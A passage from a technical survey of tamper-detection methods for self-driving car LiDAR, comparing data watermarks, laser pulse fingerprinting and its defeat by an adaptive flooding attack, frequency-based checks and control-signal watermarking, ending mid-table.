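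The pseudo-random offsets in Changalvala's improved version shift the grid, a technique called dither modulation. In the earlier example, an offset of 2 cm would move the nearest position for a 0 from 1.04 m to 1.02 m, and put the nearest position for a 1 at 1.06 m. If the offset varies, the points no longer line up. Changalvala reports that a detection program missed 0.2% of images with a plain QIM mark and 7% of images with a dithered one. Dithering therefore did little to hide the mark's presence, and its main benefit is that it makes the message harder to read.

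Changalvala's dithered version for LiDAR also repeats each three-bit value over a group of consecutive cubes, so that the computer can evaluate them together. Tests with 5 cm cubes varied the group size and the offset size. Groups of 8 to 32 cubes with offsets of at most an eighth or a quarter of the step located tampering best. With offsets of up to half a step, bit errors increased and the locations became inaccurate, but almost every tampered scan was detected.

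Large offsets should cause no more errors than small ones, because a receiver that knows the offset can subtract it. Changalvala compares the size of the offsets with the noise that QIM can tolerate, which suggests that the extraction program treated them as noise. If so, large offsets would also produce wrong bits in untouched scans. Detecting almost every tampered scan would then mean little, and the dissertation gives no false alarm rate for this version. Small offsets avoid the errors but leave the points close to the original grid. The tests therefore do not show that the dithered version is both secure and accurate, although it might well be with a receiver that subtracted the offsets properly.

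### Empty cubes

Marazzi and colleagues raise a different objection, that they could not find a rule in Changalvala and Malik's conference paper for cubes that contain no points, which most cubes don't. If the check skips an empty cube and its bits, deletions go unnoticed. If the message instead continues with the next occupied cube, a simple deletion disturbs everything after it, but they argue that a knowledgeable attacker could compensate elsewhere in the scan.

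Changalvala's check did detect deleted cars, but the simulated attacker only deleted points and made no attempt to preserve the message. No published test of the scheme covers the attacker in the objection, who knows how the scheme works. A secret message that changes with every scan and depends on each cube's position would make it much harder for that attacker to compensate for deleted points.

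Marazzi and colleagues also point out that the number of cubes grows with the third power of the resolution, so halving a cube's side produces eight times as many. At 8 cm, the space spanned by KITTI's scans contains about 1.75 billion cubes, far too many to go through ten times a second. But a scan of 120,000 points can occupy at most one cube in 14,000, and Changalvala's program processes only the points, so its running time should grow with the number of points. Changalvala and Malik published no timings to confirm this.

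## Watermarks in slices, rings and camera images

Most cubes in a grid watermark contain no points, and a watermark without a clear rule for the empty ones may miss deleted points. Partly to solve this problem, Marazzi and colleagues replaced the cubes with thin slices that run across the whole scene and hid one bit in each slice. One older scheme hides the message in rings around the sensor, and another ties it to a pair of cameras.

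### One bit per slice

The scheme divides the space around the car into slices 10 cm thick three times, from back to front, from side to side and from bottom to top. KITTI's scans span 160 by 160 by 35 m, which gives 1,600 + 1,600 + 350 = 3,550 slices. Dividing the same space into 10 cm cubes would give about 896 million cubes. Every point lies in three slices, one for each direction.

The average position of a slice's points gives its bit. If $\bar u$ is that average, measured from the slice's lower edge, and $T$ is the thickness, then

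$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar u \ge T/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } \bar u < T/2 \end{cases}$$

If a slice already has the right bit, the sensor leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the points in the half containing the average by $T/2$ into the other half.

Suppose a slice contains three points, 1, 3 and 8 cm from its lower edge. Their average is 4 cm, below the middle at 5 cm, so the slice encodes a 0. If the message requires a 1, the sensor moves the first two points up by 5 cm, to 6 and 8 cm, which raises the average to 7.3 cm. All three points stay within the slice. Moving a point forwards does not change its height or sideways position, so the sensor can mark the three directions one after another. In the version that Marazzi and colleagues tested, some points apparently moved by only 2 cm, depending on how close they were to the average.

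The computer calculates the same averages and compares the bits with the time-based message, so it has to know which moment a scan belongs to. If the message changes every 100 milliseconds and marking takes 39 milliseconds, about 39% of scans would leave the sensor after the message had changed. The computer could also try the previous message, but it would then accept a scan that was one 100-millisecond step old.

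Under this rule, deletions from a corrected slice also go undetected unless the attacker empties it. After the correction, all three points lie in the upper half of the slice, so if an attacker deletes one or two, the average stays in the upper half and the bit is still 1. If the message had required a 0, the sensor would have left the points at 1, 3 and 8 cm, and deleting the one at 1 cm would have raised the average to 5.5 cm and flipped the bit. With a random message, the sensor corrects about half of the slices.

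An added point can move the average across the middle in any slice, but slices from a horizontal cut have about 75 points each on average, so a few false points often don't move it that far. The scheme relies on an object touching many slices, and a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall spans about 73.

### When a slice is empty

The sensor skips empty slices without using up a bit of the message. Suppose the message begins 1, 0, 1, 1 and the second slice is empty. The first slice carries 1, the third carries 0 and the fourth carries 1. If an attacker puts a point into the second slice, the computer checks for 0 there, 1 in the third slice and 1 in the fourth. From then on, the computer is one bit off in the message, and about half of the later slices fail the check. Emptying a slice has the same effect.

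This rule makes it hard to delete a whole slice unnoticed, but the check can no longer show where the change was. The scheme processes all the slices in one direction before it starts on the next, so a shift near the beginning disrupts almost the entire scan. The check can then show only that something has changed, which a single authentication code for the whole scan would also show. A lost packet that emptied a slice would cause the same disruption without any attacker.

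### What the tests measured

Marazzi and colleagues tested the scheme on KITTI scans with the PointPillars detector. To test insertion, they took 14 scans and copied each visible object to a thousand other positions in the same scan. The check detected 98.6% of the copies. To test removal, they deleted 68 objects that the detector had found in 25 scans, and the check detected 64 of the deletions (94%). They saw no false alarms.

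They also tried thicker slices of 20 cm for parts of the scene more than 20 m from the sensor. The table compares the two settings. The changes to boxes are the worst cases in 16 scans, and the times are averages over 40 runs on a laptop.

| | 10 cm slices throughout | 20 cm slices beyond 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions detected | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Removals detected | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Largest shift of a detected box along one axis | 8.7 cm | 17.2 cm |
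| Largest change in a box's length | 11.5 cm | 26.4 cm |
| Largest change in a box's direction | 3.0° | 4.1° |
| Time to mark a scan | 39 ms | 41 ms |
| Time to check a scan | 32 ms | 31 ms |

The thicker slices have no clear advantage. They distort the boxes more, detection is slightly worse, and the program did not run noticeably faster even though there are about a third fewer slices. Running time probably depends more on the number of points than on the number of slices.

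The samples are small. With 64 detections out of 68, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 86% and 98%. The insertion test used thousands of copies but only 14 scenes, and copies in the same scene share a background. All the scans came from KITTI, which used one type of scanner in one city.

The insertion rate is also an average over a thousand positions per object, and Marazzi and colleagues do not break it down by distance. Slices close to the car contain more points, so a false car 10 m ahead may be harder to detect than one 70 m away, where a few extra points can easily change a sparse slice.

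Marazzi and colleagues also defined success generously. They counted an attack as detected if at least one slice at the object's position failed the check, or if a filled gap put a whole section of the scan out of step. One failed slice is a slab 10 cm thick that can be 160 m wide and 35 m high, so it locates the change in only one direction. Failed slices in all three directions narrow the position to a 10 cm cube, but the researchers did not measure how often this happened and leave the question to future work. A car that ignored isolated failures to avoid false alarms would detect fewer attacks than these rates suggest.

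The lack of false alarms is weak evidence that a real car would have few. As in the grid scheme, an untouched scan should always pass if the link has no errors and the clocks agree. On the road, false alarms would come from faults such as noise, rounding, lost packets and clock drift, none of which the tests included. The sample would be too small in any case, because even if all 55 scans from the three tests had also served as untouched controls, no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

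Marazzi and colleagues argued that the scheme would detect replayed and wholly invented scans, but they did not test it on either. The argument holds if the attacker does not know the current message, because about half of the occupied slices would fail in that case. These attacks should be easier to detect than deleting a single pedestrian, which affects only a few slices.

An attacker who knows how the scheme works is harder to stop, because anyone can read the bits from a marked scan by calculating averages, which requires no secret. Marazzi and colleagues accept this, but argue that each point belongs to three slices, so an attacker who changes one slice risks disturbing others. They did not test an attacker who knows the scheme. The sensor sets the bits in all three directions without conflict, so using three directions does not by itself make the mark unforgeable.

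### What marking costs the detector and the car

The slices distort a scan about as much as a grid of 8 cm cubes would. If the sensor has to correct half of the slices, and about half of the points in each are on the wrong side, a quarter of the points move by up to 5 cm in each direction. The typical shift is then 2.5 cm per axis, compared with 2.3 cm for the cubes. Unlike the grid scheme, the slices do not merge neighbouring points, so nearby objects keep all their points.

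The detector's boxes moved by less than 10 cm along each axis and changed in length by up to about 12 cm, which is a small error for a car in the next lane. A 3° error in direction could matter more. Software that predicted a car's path from that direction alone would place a car travelling at 20 m/s about a metre too far to one side after one second, although tracking software normally also uses positions from several scans. Marazzi and colleagues compared only the boxes and did not report average precision, so their results do not show whether marking made the detector miss objects.

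Marking also delays the data. It takes 39 milliseconds on average, and a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 1.2 m in that time. If the car also waits for the check before it acts, the total delay is 71 milliseconds, or 2.1 m. In the slowest runs, marking took 56 milliseconds and checking took 38, during which the car would cover 2.8 m. The car needs about 64 m to stop from this speed when braking at 7 m/s², so the average marking delay adds roughly 2% to the stopping distance.

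Marazzi and colleagues consider their laptop comparable to the computers in current cars. That comparison fits checking the watermark, which happens on the driving computer, better than adding it, which has to happen inside the LiDAR.

A slice crosses the whole scene, so a spinning sensor cannot calculate the averages until it has finished a turn. At ten turns a second, the oldest points are then a tenth of a second old. This adds no delay if the driving software collects a full turn before detecting objects, as detectors tested on KITTI do. Software that processes each part of a turn as it arrives would have to wait for the full turn instead.

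### Rings around the sensor

Long, Xie and colleagues had presented a similar idea at a Chinese control conference in 2021, dividing the space around the sensor into concentric spherical shells. Marazzi and colleagues call these shells "spherical rings" and describe how the scheme works.

The sensor compares each new scan with the previous one using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either scan to the nearest point in the other. It marks only regions that have changed by more than a threshold. In each shell, it moves the selected points slightly towards or away from itself until their average distance encodes the right bit. The computer divides the space into the same shells and reads the bits from the average distances.

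Changing only the distances keeps each point on its laser beam, so the sensor needs to send only the point's distance. Watermarks in cubes and slices lack this practical advantage.

Long and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.98, depending on driving conditions, and a false positive rate of 0.08 to 0.31. The accuracy is similar to that of the slices, but the data and attacks were different. The false positive rate would make the scheme unusable as a trigger for braking. If it applies to individual scans, a car making ten scans a second would have 0.8 to 3.1 false alarms a second.

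Comparing scans may cause many of these errors. The computer receives only marked scans, so it could select slightly different regions from the ones the sensor marked. This could also explain why the errors vary with driving conditions, since consecutive scans differ more when the car or the traffic moves faster.

The scheme's published weakness is that it checks distance but not direction. Marazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker could move an obstacle's points from in front of the car to behind it, at the same distance from the sensor, without changing the average for that shell. For the same reason, a shell that fails the check shows how far away the tampering is but not which side of the car it is on.

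Checking a scan for the watermark takes 96 milliseconds, compared with 10 for adding the watermark. Scans arrive every 100 milliseconds, so the check barely finishes before the next one.

### Tying the points to the cameras

In *ALERT* (2018), Bahirat, Shah and colleagues took the watermark's message from the scene itself. Two of them had previously tried to detect forged LiDAR scans without a watermark, by looking for unnatural point densities and for points visible behind a solid object. They designed these methods only for added objects. The University of Texas at Dallas' *Robust 3D Surveillance* (2019), the project's final report, reports that the methods were more than 95% accurate for certain kinds of forgery but could not handle all kinds. Fragile watermarks for 3D models already existed, but they required knowing which points were connected, as in a computer model's surface, and a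 LiDAR scan has no such connections.

ALERT stands for "Authentication, Localization, and Estimation of Risks and Threats". It uses a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the size of this shift gives its distance. According to Marazzi and colleagues, ALERT works as follows:

1. The system calculates a depth map, an image of distances, from each pair of camera images.
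2. It derives a message from the depth map and hides it in the LiDAR points.
3. It hides the information needed to read that message in the camera images, as a second watermark.
4. The driving computer reads the camera watermark, uses it to read the LiDAR watermark, and compares the result with the depth map.

If the LiDAR watermark fails, ALERT compares the LiDAR data with the other sensor's data to find the altered region. It then estimates the danger from where the tampering is and how it develops over time, for the driving software to take into account. None of the other schemes estimates the danger, although a car needs such an estimate to slow down for a minor alarm and stop for a serious one.

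The message depends on the scene, unlike in the cube and slice schemes, so a LiDAR mark copied from a different scan should not match the current camera images.

The dependence on cameras is also ALERT's main weakness. Marazzi and colleagues point out that an attack on the camera data could compromise the protection of both sensors. An attacker could also replay a camera recording together with the LiDAR scans from the same moment, and the two would still match. Adding the current time to the message would presumably prevent this. Marazzi and colleagues put the computation time at over 0.3 seconds, during which three new scans arrive and a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m. They were promoting a competing scheme, but the first two criticisms follow from ALERT's design. Faster hardware might reduce the third problem.

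The US patent *Dynamic Watermarking of Vehicle Camera Images* (2021) describes a simpler mark that protects only the camera. While the ignition is on, a processor selects a set of pixels in each image and inserts a randomly generated watermark there. A second processor works out which pixels and which watermark to expect, and rejects the image as false if they do not match. Judging by the patent's flow charts, this check would expose an image substituted for the camera's own. The check covers only the selected pixels, so it might not reveal a change elsewhere in a genuine image.

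### How the LiDAR schemes compare

The four LiDAR schemes differ most in how precisely they can locate a change. Their processing times were measured on different computers and data, so they are only good enough to tell whether a scheme can roughly keep up with the sensor.

| Scheme | What carries the message | How closely it can locate a change | Time per scan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
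| Cubes (2019) | Position of the one point in each cube | One cube | Not published | No stated rule for empty cubes |
| Rings (2021) | Average distance of points in a shell | A range of distances, in any direction | 10 ms to mark, 96 ms to check | Ignores direction |
| ALERT (2018) | LiDAR points, with a message based on stereo depth | The region where the sensors disagree | Over 300 ms | Depends on camera data; open to replay of both sensors |
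| Slices (2024) | Average position of points in a slice | A 10 cm cube at best, almost the whole scan at worst | 39 ms to mark, 32 ms to check | A corrected slice can hide a partial deletion |

The slice scheme has been tested the most thoroughly against both added and deleted objects, and it is fast enough for a car. The cube scheme is more sensitive to small changes, because a slice can gain several false points without its bit changing. A cube scheme with a clear rule for gaps might do better than either, but nobody has published a test of one.

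### Since 2024

Marazzi and colleagues published their program, so other researchers can repeat the tests or look for attacks on the scheme. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, no published attack on the scheme, and no newer watermark of this kind for LiDAR data in cars. Phadke, Dipto and Rana (2025), in *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments*, list watermarks among the defences against tampering but do not build or test one. Their simulated scans could help test watermarks because they include exact records of the vehicle's position.

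*Deep Neural Watermarking for Robust Copyright Protection in 3D Point Clouds* (2025) and *Geometry-Preserving Blind Watermarking for Raw 3D Point Clouds* (2026) instead present robust marks, which are meant to last. The 2026 paper notes that software repeatedly thins, merges and filters raw scans before anyone uses them. A fragile mark would probably break at the first step, so a car would have to check it before any other program processed the scan.

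No carmaker or LiDAR maker appears to have announced a production vehicle that uses a data watermark on its point clouds. The slice scheme was runner-up for the Zoox AutoDriving Security Award, named after an American robotaxi company, but that doesn't show that Zoox or anyone else uses the method.

The industry's plans rely on cryptography instead of watermarks. *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle*, a proposal for future self-driving cars, protects LiDAR, radar and camera data on the car's network with MACsec, the standard that secures Ethernet one link at a time. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI-Defined Vehicles Increase Pressure On Auto Ethernet Reliability* also describes MACsec as the means of protecting sensor data on these networks, and says it encrypts as fast as the link can carry data. A carmaker can add MACsec to the network hardware without changing any LiDAR points. The slice watermark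 would require a LiDAR maker to build the marking into the sensor, and a detector that tolerates points up to 5 cm out of place along each axis.

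## Marks in the laser pulse and in the car's own movements

A data watermark protects a scan only from the moment the sensor adds it. Two other marks act earlier, before the scan exists. A pulse fingerprint is a random feature of each laser pulse or pair of pulses that lets the sensor recognise its own echo. A control watermark is a small, secret, random change that the car makes to its steering or throttle commands. Genuine sensor data should then show the resulting movement.

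### A fingerprint made from a leak

In 2018, Matsumura, Sugawara and Sakiyama proposed an early pulse fingerprint based on AES, the standard algorithm for encrypting data. The power a chip draws while running AES varies slightly with the data and the secret key. Security engineers usually treat this leak as a weakness, because an eavesdropper can use it to work out the key. Their design used the leak to vary the strength of the LiDAR's light. An attacker without the key can't predict the variations, so false light doesn't carry them.

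But the sensor has to recognise the pattern after the light has bounced off something. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a surface's material, size and roughness all distort the strength of an echo, so the returning pattern may be unrecognisable. This is a serious objection to any fingerprint that depends on brightness alone.

### Pairs of pulses

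Commercial sensors use timing instead. In 2024, Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues explained the principle in *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*. The sensor fires two pulses for each measurement and chooses the interval between them at random. It accepts two incoming pulses as an echo only if their interval is close enough to the one it has just used:

$$|T_{\text{received}} - T_{\text{fired}}| \le \frac{T_\alpha}{2}$$

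$T_\alpha$ is the width of the window of pulse intervals that the sensor accepts. If the sensor fires two pulses 400 nanoseconds apart and the window is 40 nanoseconds wide, it accepts intervals from 380 to 420 nanoseconds. It ignores a single foreign pulse or a pair with spacing outside that range.

Makers publish little about pulse fingerprinting, so Sato and colleagues had to infer how Hesai's XT32 works from the pulses they measured. The XT32, the only fingerprinted sensor of the nine they studied, withstood flooding far better than the others. The attack removed 113 points, or 2.1% of those within reach, compared with 78% on the VLP-16. Apollo's detector still missed the car in up to 32% of the simulated cases, but none of the 70 simulated drives with this sensor ended in a collision, probably because the tracking software made up for the missed detections.

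The fingerprint was much less effective against injection. When Sato and colleagues simulated a false car of which only about 100 random points got past the check, the attack's success rate fell by just 3% on average. Many detectors will report a car made of a hundred points or fewer, whereas a removal attack that deletes only a hundred points from a nearby car leaves most of it in the scan. The simulation assumed that the points that got through landed where the attacker wanted them, which nobody has demonstrated on a fingerprinted sensor.

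### How an adaptive attack got through

The tolerance window is the weak point. A sensor can't require an exact match, because it would then reject some of its own echoes. Two false pulses therefore pass if their spacing falls inside the window. The more densely false pulses arrive, the more pairs they form, and at a high enough density some pair always fits, whichever interval the sensor picked. Hayakawa and colleagues compare this to a master key.

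The original flooding attack couldn't reach that density because the laser overheated and its pulses became weaker than the true echoes. The adaptive version fires only while the sensor points at the object the attacker wants to hide, so the laser can cool in between. The table shows the share of points that each attack removed from a window 20° wide and 16° high in stationary tests.

| Sensor | Original flooding | Adaptive attack |
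|---|---|---|
| Livox Mid-360 | 100% | Not needed |
| Hesai XT32 | 20% | 96% |
| Hesai AT128 | 3% | 99% |

The XT32's 20% is higher than the 2.1% in the nine-sensor study because Hayakawa and colleagues used a more intense flood. The Mid-360 apparently had such a wide tolerance window that its fingerprint gave no protection, even against the older attack. A datasheet that lists pulse fingerprinting is therefore little evidence of security unless the maker also states how strict the check is.

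More than 95% of the objects in KITTI that are over 6 m away would fit inside the window. In an outdoor test with a parked car 12 m from an XT32, Apollo's detector missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

The evidence from a moving car is weaker. In the 2025 road tests, Sato and colleagues tried the adaptive attack on an AT128 approaching a pedestrian, with Apollo's version of PointPillars as the detector. These are the results at 60 km/h:

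| Distance to the pedestrian | Missed under attack | Missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 27% | 68% |

Beyond 40 m the attack clearly worked. Between 20 and 30 m it made no difference, since the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to scans where their equipment missed the sensor's light. They may be right, but the last column suggests that the detector was also poorly suited to this sensor. With a braking distance of about 20 m, a car that detects a pedestrian at 40 m has 1.2 seconds to react. The test therefore doesn't show that the adaptive attack can hide a pedestrian until it is too late to stop, as the original flood did on an unfingerprinted sensor.

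The attacker also needs to know roughly where the sensor is pointing. Hayakawa and colleagues found this harder with the AT128 because of its complicated vertical scan pattern. Sensors whose scan settings vary would also be harder to predict, though the researchers consider this a minor obstacle.

### The cost of a stricter fingerprint

A longer code, with more pulses for each measurement, would help but would shorten the sensor's range. Eye-safety rules limit the laser's power, so each of $N$ pulses gets only about $1/N$ of it. Since an echo weakens with the square of the distance, the range falls to about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of what it was. A sensor that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach about 141 m with two and 100 m with four.

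Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that are complex but need few pulses, or using a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, at which the eye tolerates more light. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest checking more features of the pulses that the sensor already sends, such as their strength and width, but expect this to require costly hardware changes.

### The 2026 Keio chip

In October 2026, a group at Keio University in Japan published a chip built on that idea. Several of its members had also worked on the adaptive attack. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a sensor that fires two pulses per measurement and chooses both the interval between them and the ratio of their strengths at random. It accepts a pair of incoming pulses only if both match:

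$$|T_{\text{received}} - T_{\text{fired}}| \le \tau, \qquad |\rho_{\text{received}} - \rho_{\text{fired}}| \le \epsilon$$

$T$ is again the interval between the two pulses, $\rho$ is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the tolerances.

The ratio avoids the problem with the AES design. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same surface within a few hundred nanoseconds, so anything that weakens one weakens the other by the same factor. For example, if the first pulse has strength 5 and the second has strength 3, their ratio is 1.67. If a dark coat returns a thousandth of the light, the echoes have strengths 0.005 and 0.003, and the ratio is still 1.67. This holds as long as the receiver responds in proportion to the light and a strong echo doesn't saturate it.

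The second condition makes an accidental match rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random false pair passes the interval check one time in five and the ratio check one time in ten. If the two are independent, it passes both one time in 50. Among 20 independent false pairs, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

with the interval check alone, and $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ with both. A second feature thus helps a great deal, but the protection still depends on how many false pairs arrive and how tight the tolerances are.

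To do this, the sensor has to change the strength of its laser from one pulse to the next, within microseconds, which ordinary laser drivers can't do. The new driver sets the strength anywhere from 10% to 100% by varying how long a small capacitor charges before it discharges through the laser. The receiver also has to measure the strength of each pulse without using too much power. Useful light reaches a LiDAR less than 1% of the time, so the chip converts the signal into numbers only when it detects a pulse, which cuts the converter's power use by 99%.

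The chip takes three samples around each peak, one nanosecond apart, with heights $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$. On its own, that spacing would limit the distance resolution to 15 cm. The chip therefore fits a parabola through the three samples and calculates how long after the middle one the peak comes:

$$\delta = \frac{T_s}{2}\cdot\frac{V_C - V_A}{2V_B - V_A - V_C}$$

Here $T_s$ is the time between samples. If the heights are 6, 10 and 8, the peak comes 0.17 nanoseconds after the middle sample, which moves the point by 2.5 cm. Nonaka and colleagues report a resolution of 1 cm with this method. Their prototype measured distances up to 120 m on a surface that reflects 90% of the light, and up to 50 m on one that reflects 10%.

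They then aimed the original flooding attack at the prototype, with a pedestrian 40 m away. Without the fingerprint, every measurement failed and the pedestrian was not visible. With it, the sensor kept 73% of the point cloud and the pedestrian was visible. Without an attack, both versions measured every point correctly.

Losing 27% of the points would probably not hide anyone if the loss were spread evenly. By the estimate used earlier, a car 40 m away returns 72 points, and about 53 would remain. In the 2025 road tests, flooding apparently had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

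The 73% comes from checking fingerprints in recorded data, not on the chip as it ran. The researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at a different strength each time, and applied the strength check afterwards. The two echoes they compared therefore came from separate scans instead of one pair of pulses, and the ratio didn't change at random from shot to shot. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this and list live checking on the chip as future work. The experiment supports the principle that strength can separate true echoes from flooding, but a finished sensor could do better or worse than 73%.

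They tested it indoors and only against the original flood. Under their threat model, an attacker can freely choose the timing and strength of the false pulses, so the obvious next test is the adaptive attack, which defeated the fingerprints already on sale.

The design also doesn't cover an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses. A relayed pair is a copy, so it has the right interval and can have the right ratio. But the attacker can't know the random values in advance, so the copies can only produce points farther away than the attacker. The design doesn't cover mirrors either, because they reflect the sensor's original pulses.

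### Recognising light by its frequency

Frequency-modulated LiDAR, or FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous wave), can tell its own light without sending coded pulses. The sensor raises the frequency of a continuous laser beam steadily, in a ramp, and mixes the returning light with the light it is sending out at that moment. Because the echo left earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference between the two, the beat frequency, gives the distance:

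$$f_{\text{beat}} = S\,\frac{2d}{c}$$

$S$ is the steepness of the ramp. If the frequency rises by 1 gigahertz every 10 microseconds, an object 40 m away produces a beat of about 27 megahertz. An object's motion also shifts the beat, which is how the sensor measures speed. Light from an unrelated laser doesn't follow the ramp and produces no steady beat, so the receiver largely ignores it.

This gives an FMCW sensor better initial protection than a pulsed one, but an attacker who could imitate the ramp might still produce a false beat. In *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption*, Rezaei and Hussein (2023) used computer models to study the weaknesses of LiDAR systems and proposed encrypting the frequency of the beam. One way is to vary the steepness of the ramp at random, so that an attacker can't prepare a matching one. Nonaka and colleagues consider FMCW sensors too expensive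 for much of the car market.

Hu and colleagues propose using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes. An echo from a stationary object picks up the shift twice, because the car is moving towards the object as the light goes out and again as it comes back. Light from a stationary attacker picks it up once. For a car moving at speed $v$ and light of wavelength $\lambda$, the shifts are

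$$\Delta f_{\text{echo}} = \frac{2v}{\lambda}, \qquad \Delta f_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

At 20 m/s and 905 nanometres, the Doppler shift is 44 megahertz for a true echo and 22 megahertz for the spoofed light. The check tests each point separately, so even a perfect shape does not help a phantom car pass.

The idea has physical limits. Both shifts are zero when the car is standing still. An oncoming vehicle also changes the shift of a genuine echo, so the check has to allow for the object's own speed. A 5-nanosecond pulse is spread over roughly 90 megahertz, which is more than the frequency difference the check has to detect. Hu and colleagues built a test set-up to show that a LiDAR could extract the shift with minor modifications, but the method seems better suited to sensors with a continuous beam. Most of their results on detecting attacks are numerical. They also consider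 attackers who could try to imitate the expected shift by controlling their own speed and frequency.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantum secured LiDAR with Gaussian modulated coherent states* that all of these marks have a theoretical weakness, because an attacker could measure any ordinary light signal and send back a perfect copy. They propose randomly varying two properties of very weak light. Under quantum mechanics, it is impossible to measure both exactly, so an attacker who measures the light and sends a copy inevitably adds noise. The sensor estimates the noise in the returning signal and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. They tested this only in simulation, for a target trying to avoid detection, which is more of a military problem than a road one. A mirror would also pass this test, because it reflects the light without measuring it.

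### Nudging the steering

A control watermark tests whether sensor data matches the car's own movements, rather than where the light came from. Satchidanandan and Kumar described this method, dynamic watermarking, in 2017 for machines that act on sensor data sent over a network. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. If the signal steers the car a fraction of a degree to the left, sensors that haven't been tampered with should report a slight drift left. An attacker who feeds the controller invented or old data doesn't know the signal, so the data won't show that drift.

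Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the method to cars that turn and change speed. At time step $n$, the car's position, heading and speed make up its state $x_n$, and the sensors report $y_n$:

$$x_{n+1} = A_n x_n + B_n(u_n + e_n) + w_n$$

$$y_n = C_n x_n + z_n$$

$A_n$ describes how the car moves without commands, $B_n$ how it responds to commands, and $C_n$ what the sensors measure. $u_n$ is the normal command and $e_n$ is the secret watermark. The disturbances $w_n$, such as wind and bumps, and the sensor errors $z_n$ are unknown to the car.

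The computer also keeps its own estimate $\hat x_n$ of the state, which takes the watermark into account. It compares what the sensors should report with what they do report:

$$r_n = C_n\hat x_n - y_n$$

The first of two tests multiplies each difference $r_n$ by the watermark from a few steps earlier and averages the products. With honest data the average tends to zero, because the estimate already accounts for the nudge, leaving only random errors. Replayed data reflects an old nudge instead of the current one, so $r_n$ still contains a trace of the current nudge and the average moves away from zero.

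The second test checks whether the differences are about as large as they normally are. It is needed because an attacker could leave the genuine measurements in place and add unrelated false values to them. The altered measurements would still contain the true response to the nudge and pass the first test, but they would fail the second because the false values make the differences too large. Porter and colleagues prove that a persistent attack of the kind they model, a generalised form of replay, can't pass both tests for ever.

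For ever is too long for a car, so the practical version uses a short sliding window. A simplified example shows what sets the delay. Suppose the nudges change the car's speed by a random amount, typically 0.1 m/s per step, and the sensor measures each change with a typical error of 0.2 m/s. Under replay, the average product tends to $0.1^2 = 0.01$. With honest data, it scatters around zero by about $0.1\times0.2/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ steps. The replay stands out by three times the scatter once

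$$N = \left(\frac{3\times0.2}{0.1}\right)^2 = 36$$

At ten steps a second, that takes 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 60 m. Doubling the nudge would cut the delay to 0.9 seconds, but passengers would feel the nudge more. More accurate sensors also shorten the delay.

### A simulated car and a small rover

Porter and colleagues first simulated a car following a 1,137 m path at up to 7 m/s (25 km/h), with nudges to the throttle and steering. After 50 seconds, the attacker replaced the sensor data with a recording from an earlier run, blending the two over 0.15 seconds to avoid a sudden jump. In 200 attacked runs, the test statistic rose sharply as the replay began and generally stayed above the alarm threshold.

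However, the simulated sensors' random error had a standard deviation of only 0.0001 in every unit, which is a tenth of a millimetre for position. Real errors of a few centimetres would hide the nudges far better, so the speed of detection in this simulation is a poor guide to the speed in a real car.

The second test used a rover a tenth the size of a car, on a 38.8 m track at up to 1.8 m/s. The researchers started the replay 15 seconds into each of 20 runs and stopped the rover remotely when the false data led it off the track. The statistic rose more gradually than in the first test but again stayed above the threshold.

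The nudges had a standard deviation of about 0.14 m/s for the commanded speed, or 8% of the rover's top speed, and about 4° for the steering angle. Passengers in a full-sized car would notice proportionally sized nudges. The researchers also first ran the simulated car 200 times and the rover 100 times along the test path to calculate how large the differences normally are at each point. A car on public roads doesn't make calibration runs on every route, so it would need a model that works on new roads.

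The threshold was set so that 0.2% of checks on attack-free data raised a false alarm. At ten checks a second, that would average one false alarm every 50 seconds, far too often for each to trigger emergency braking.

Neither test used LiDAR. The rover's position and heading came from a motion-capture system, which uses fixed cameras in the laboratory. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) mentions a proposal to validate LiDAR measurements with dynamic watermarking, but Porter's experiments support that use only indirectly. A car that works out its position by matching successive LiDAR scans could in principle run the same tests on its position estimates.

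### Which attacks each mark can reveal

The control watermark has an advantage over every mark inside the sensor because its secret is in the driving computer. Malware in the LiDAR that replays old scans or invents new ones lacks the secret it needs to imitate the right nudges. A pulse fingerprint can't detect this tampering, because the malware changes the points after the sensor has accepted the light.

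The tests can miss some attacks because they look at the car's own movement. If an attacker deletes a pedestrian and leaves the road and buildings alone, the rest of the scan still shows every nudge correctly. The table is for a car that calculates its position from LiDAR scans.

| Attack | Pulse fingerprint | Control watermark |
|---|---|---|
| False points or flooding from another laser | Rejects much of it, but the adaptive attack beat fingerprints based on intervals alone | Misses it unless it upsets the car's estimate of its own movement |
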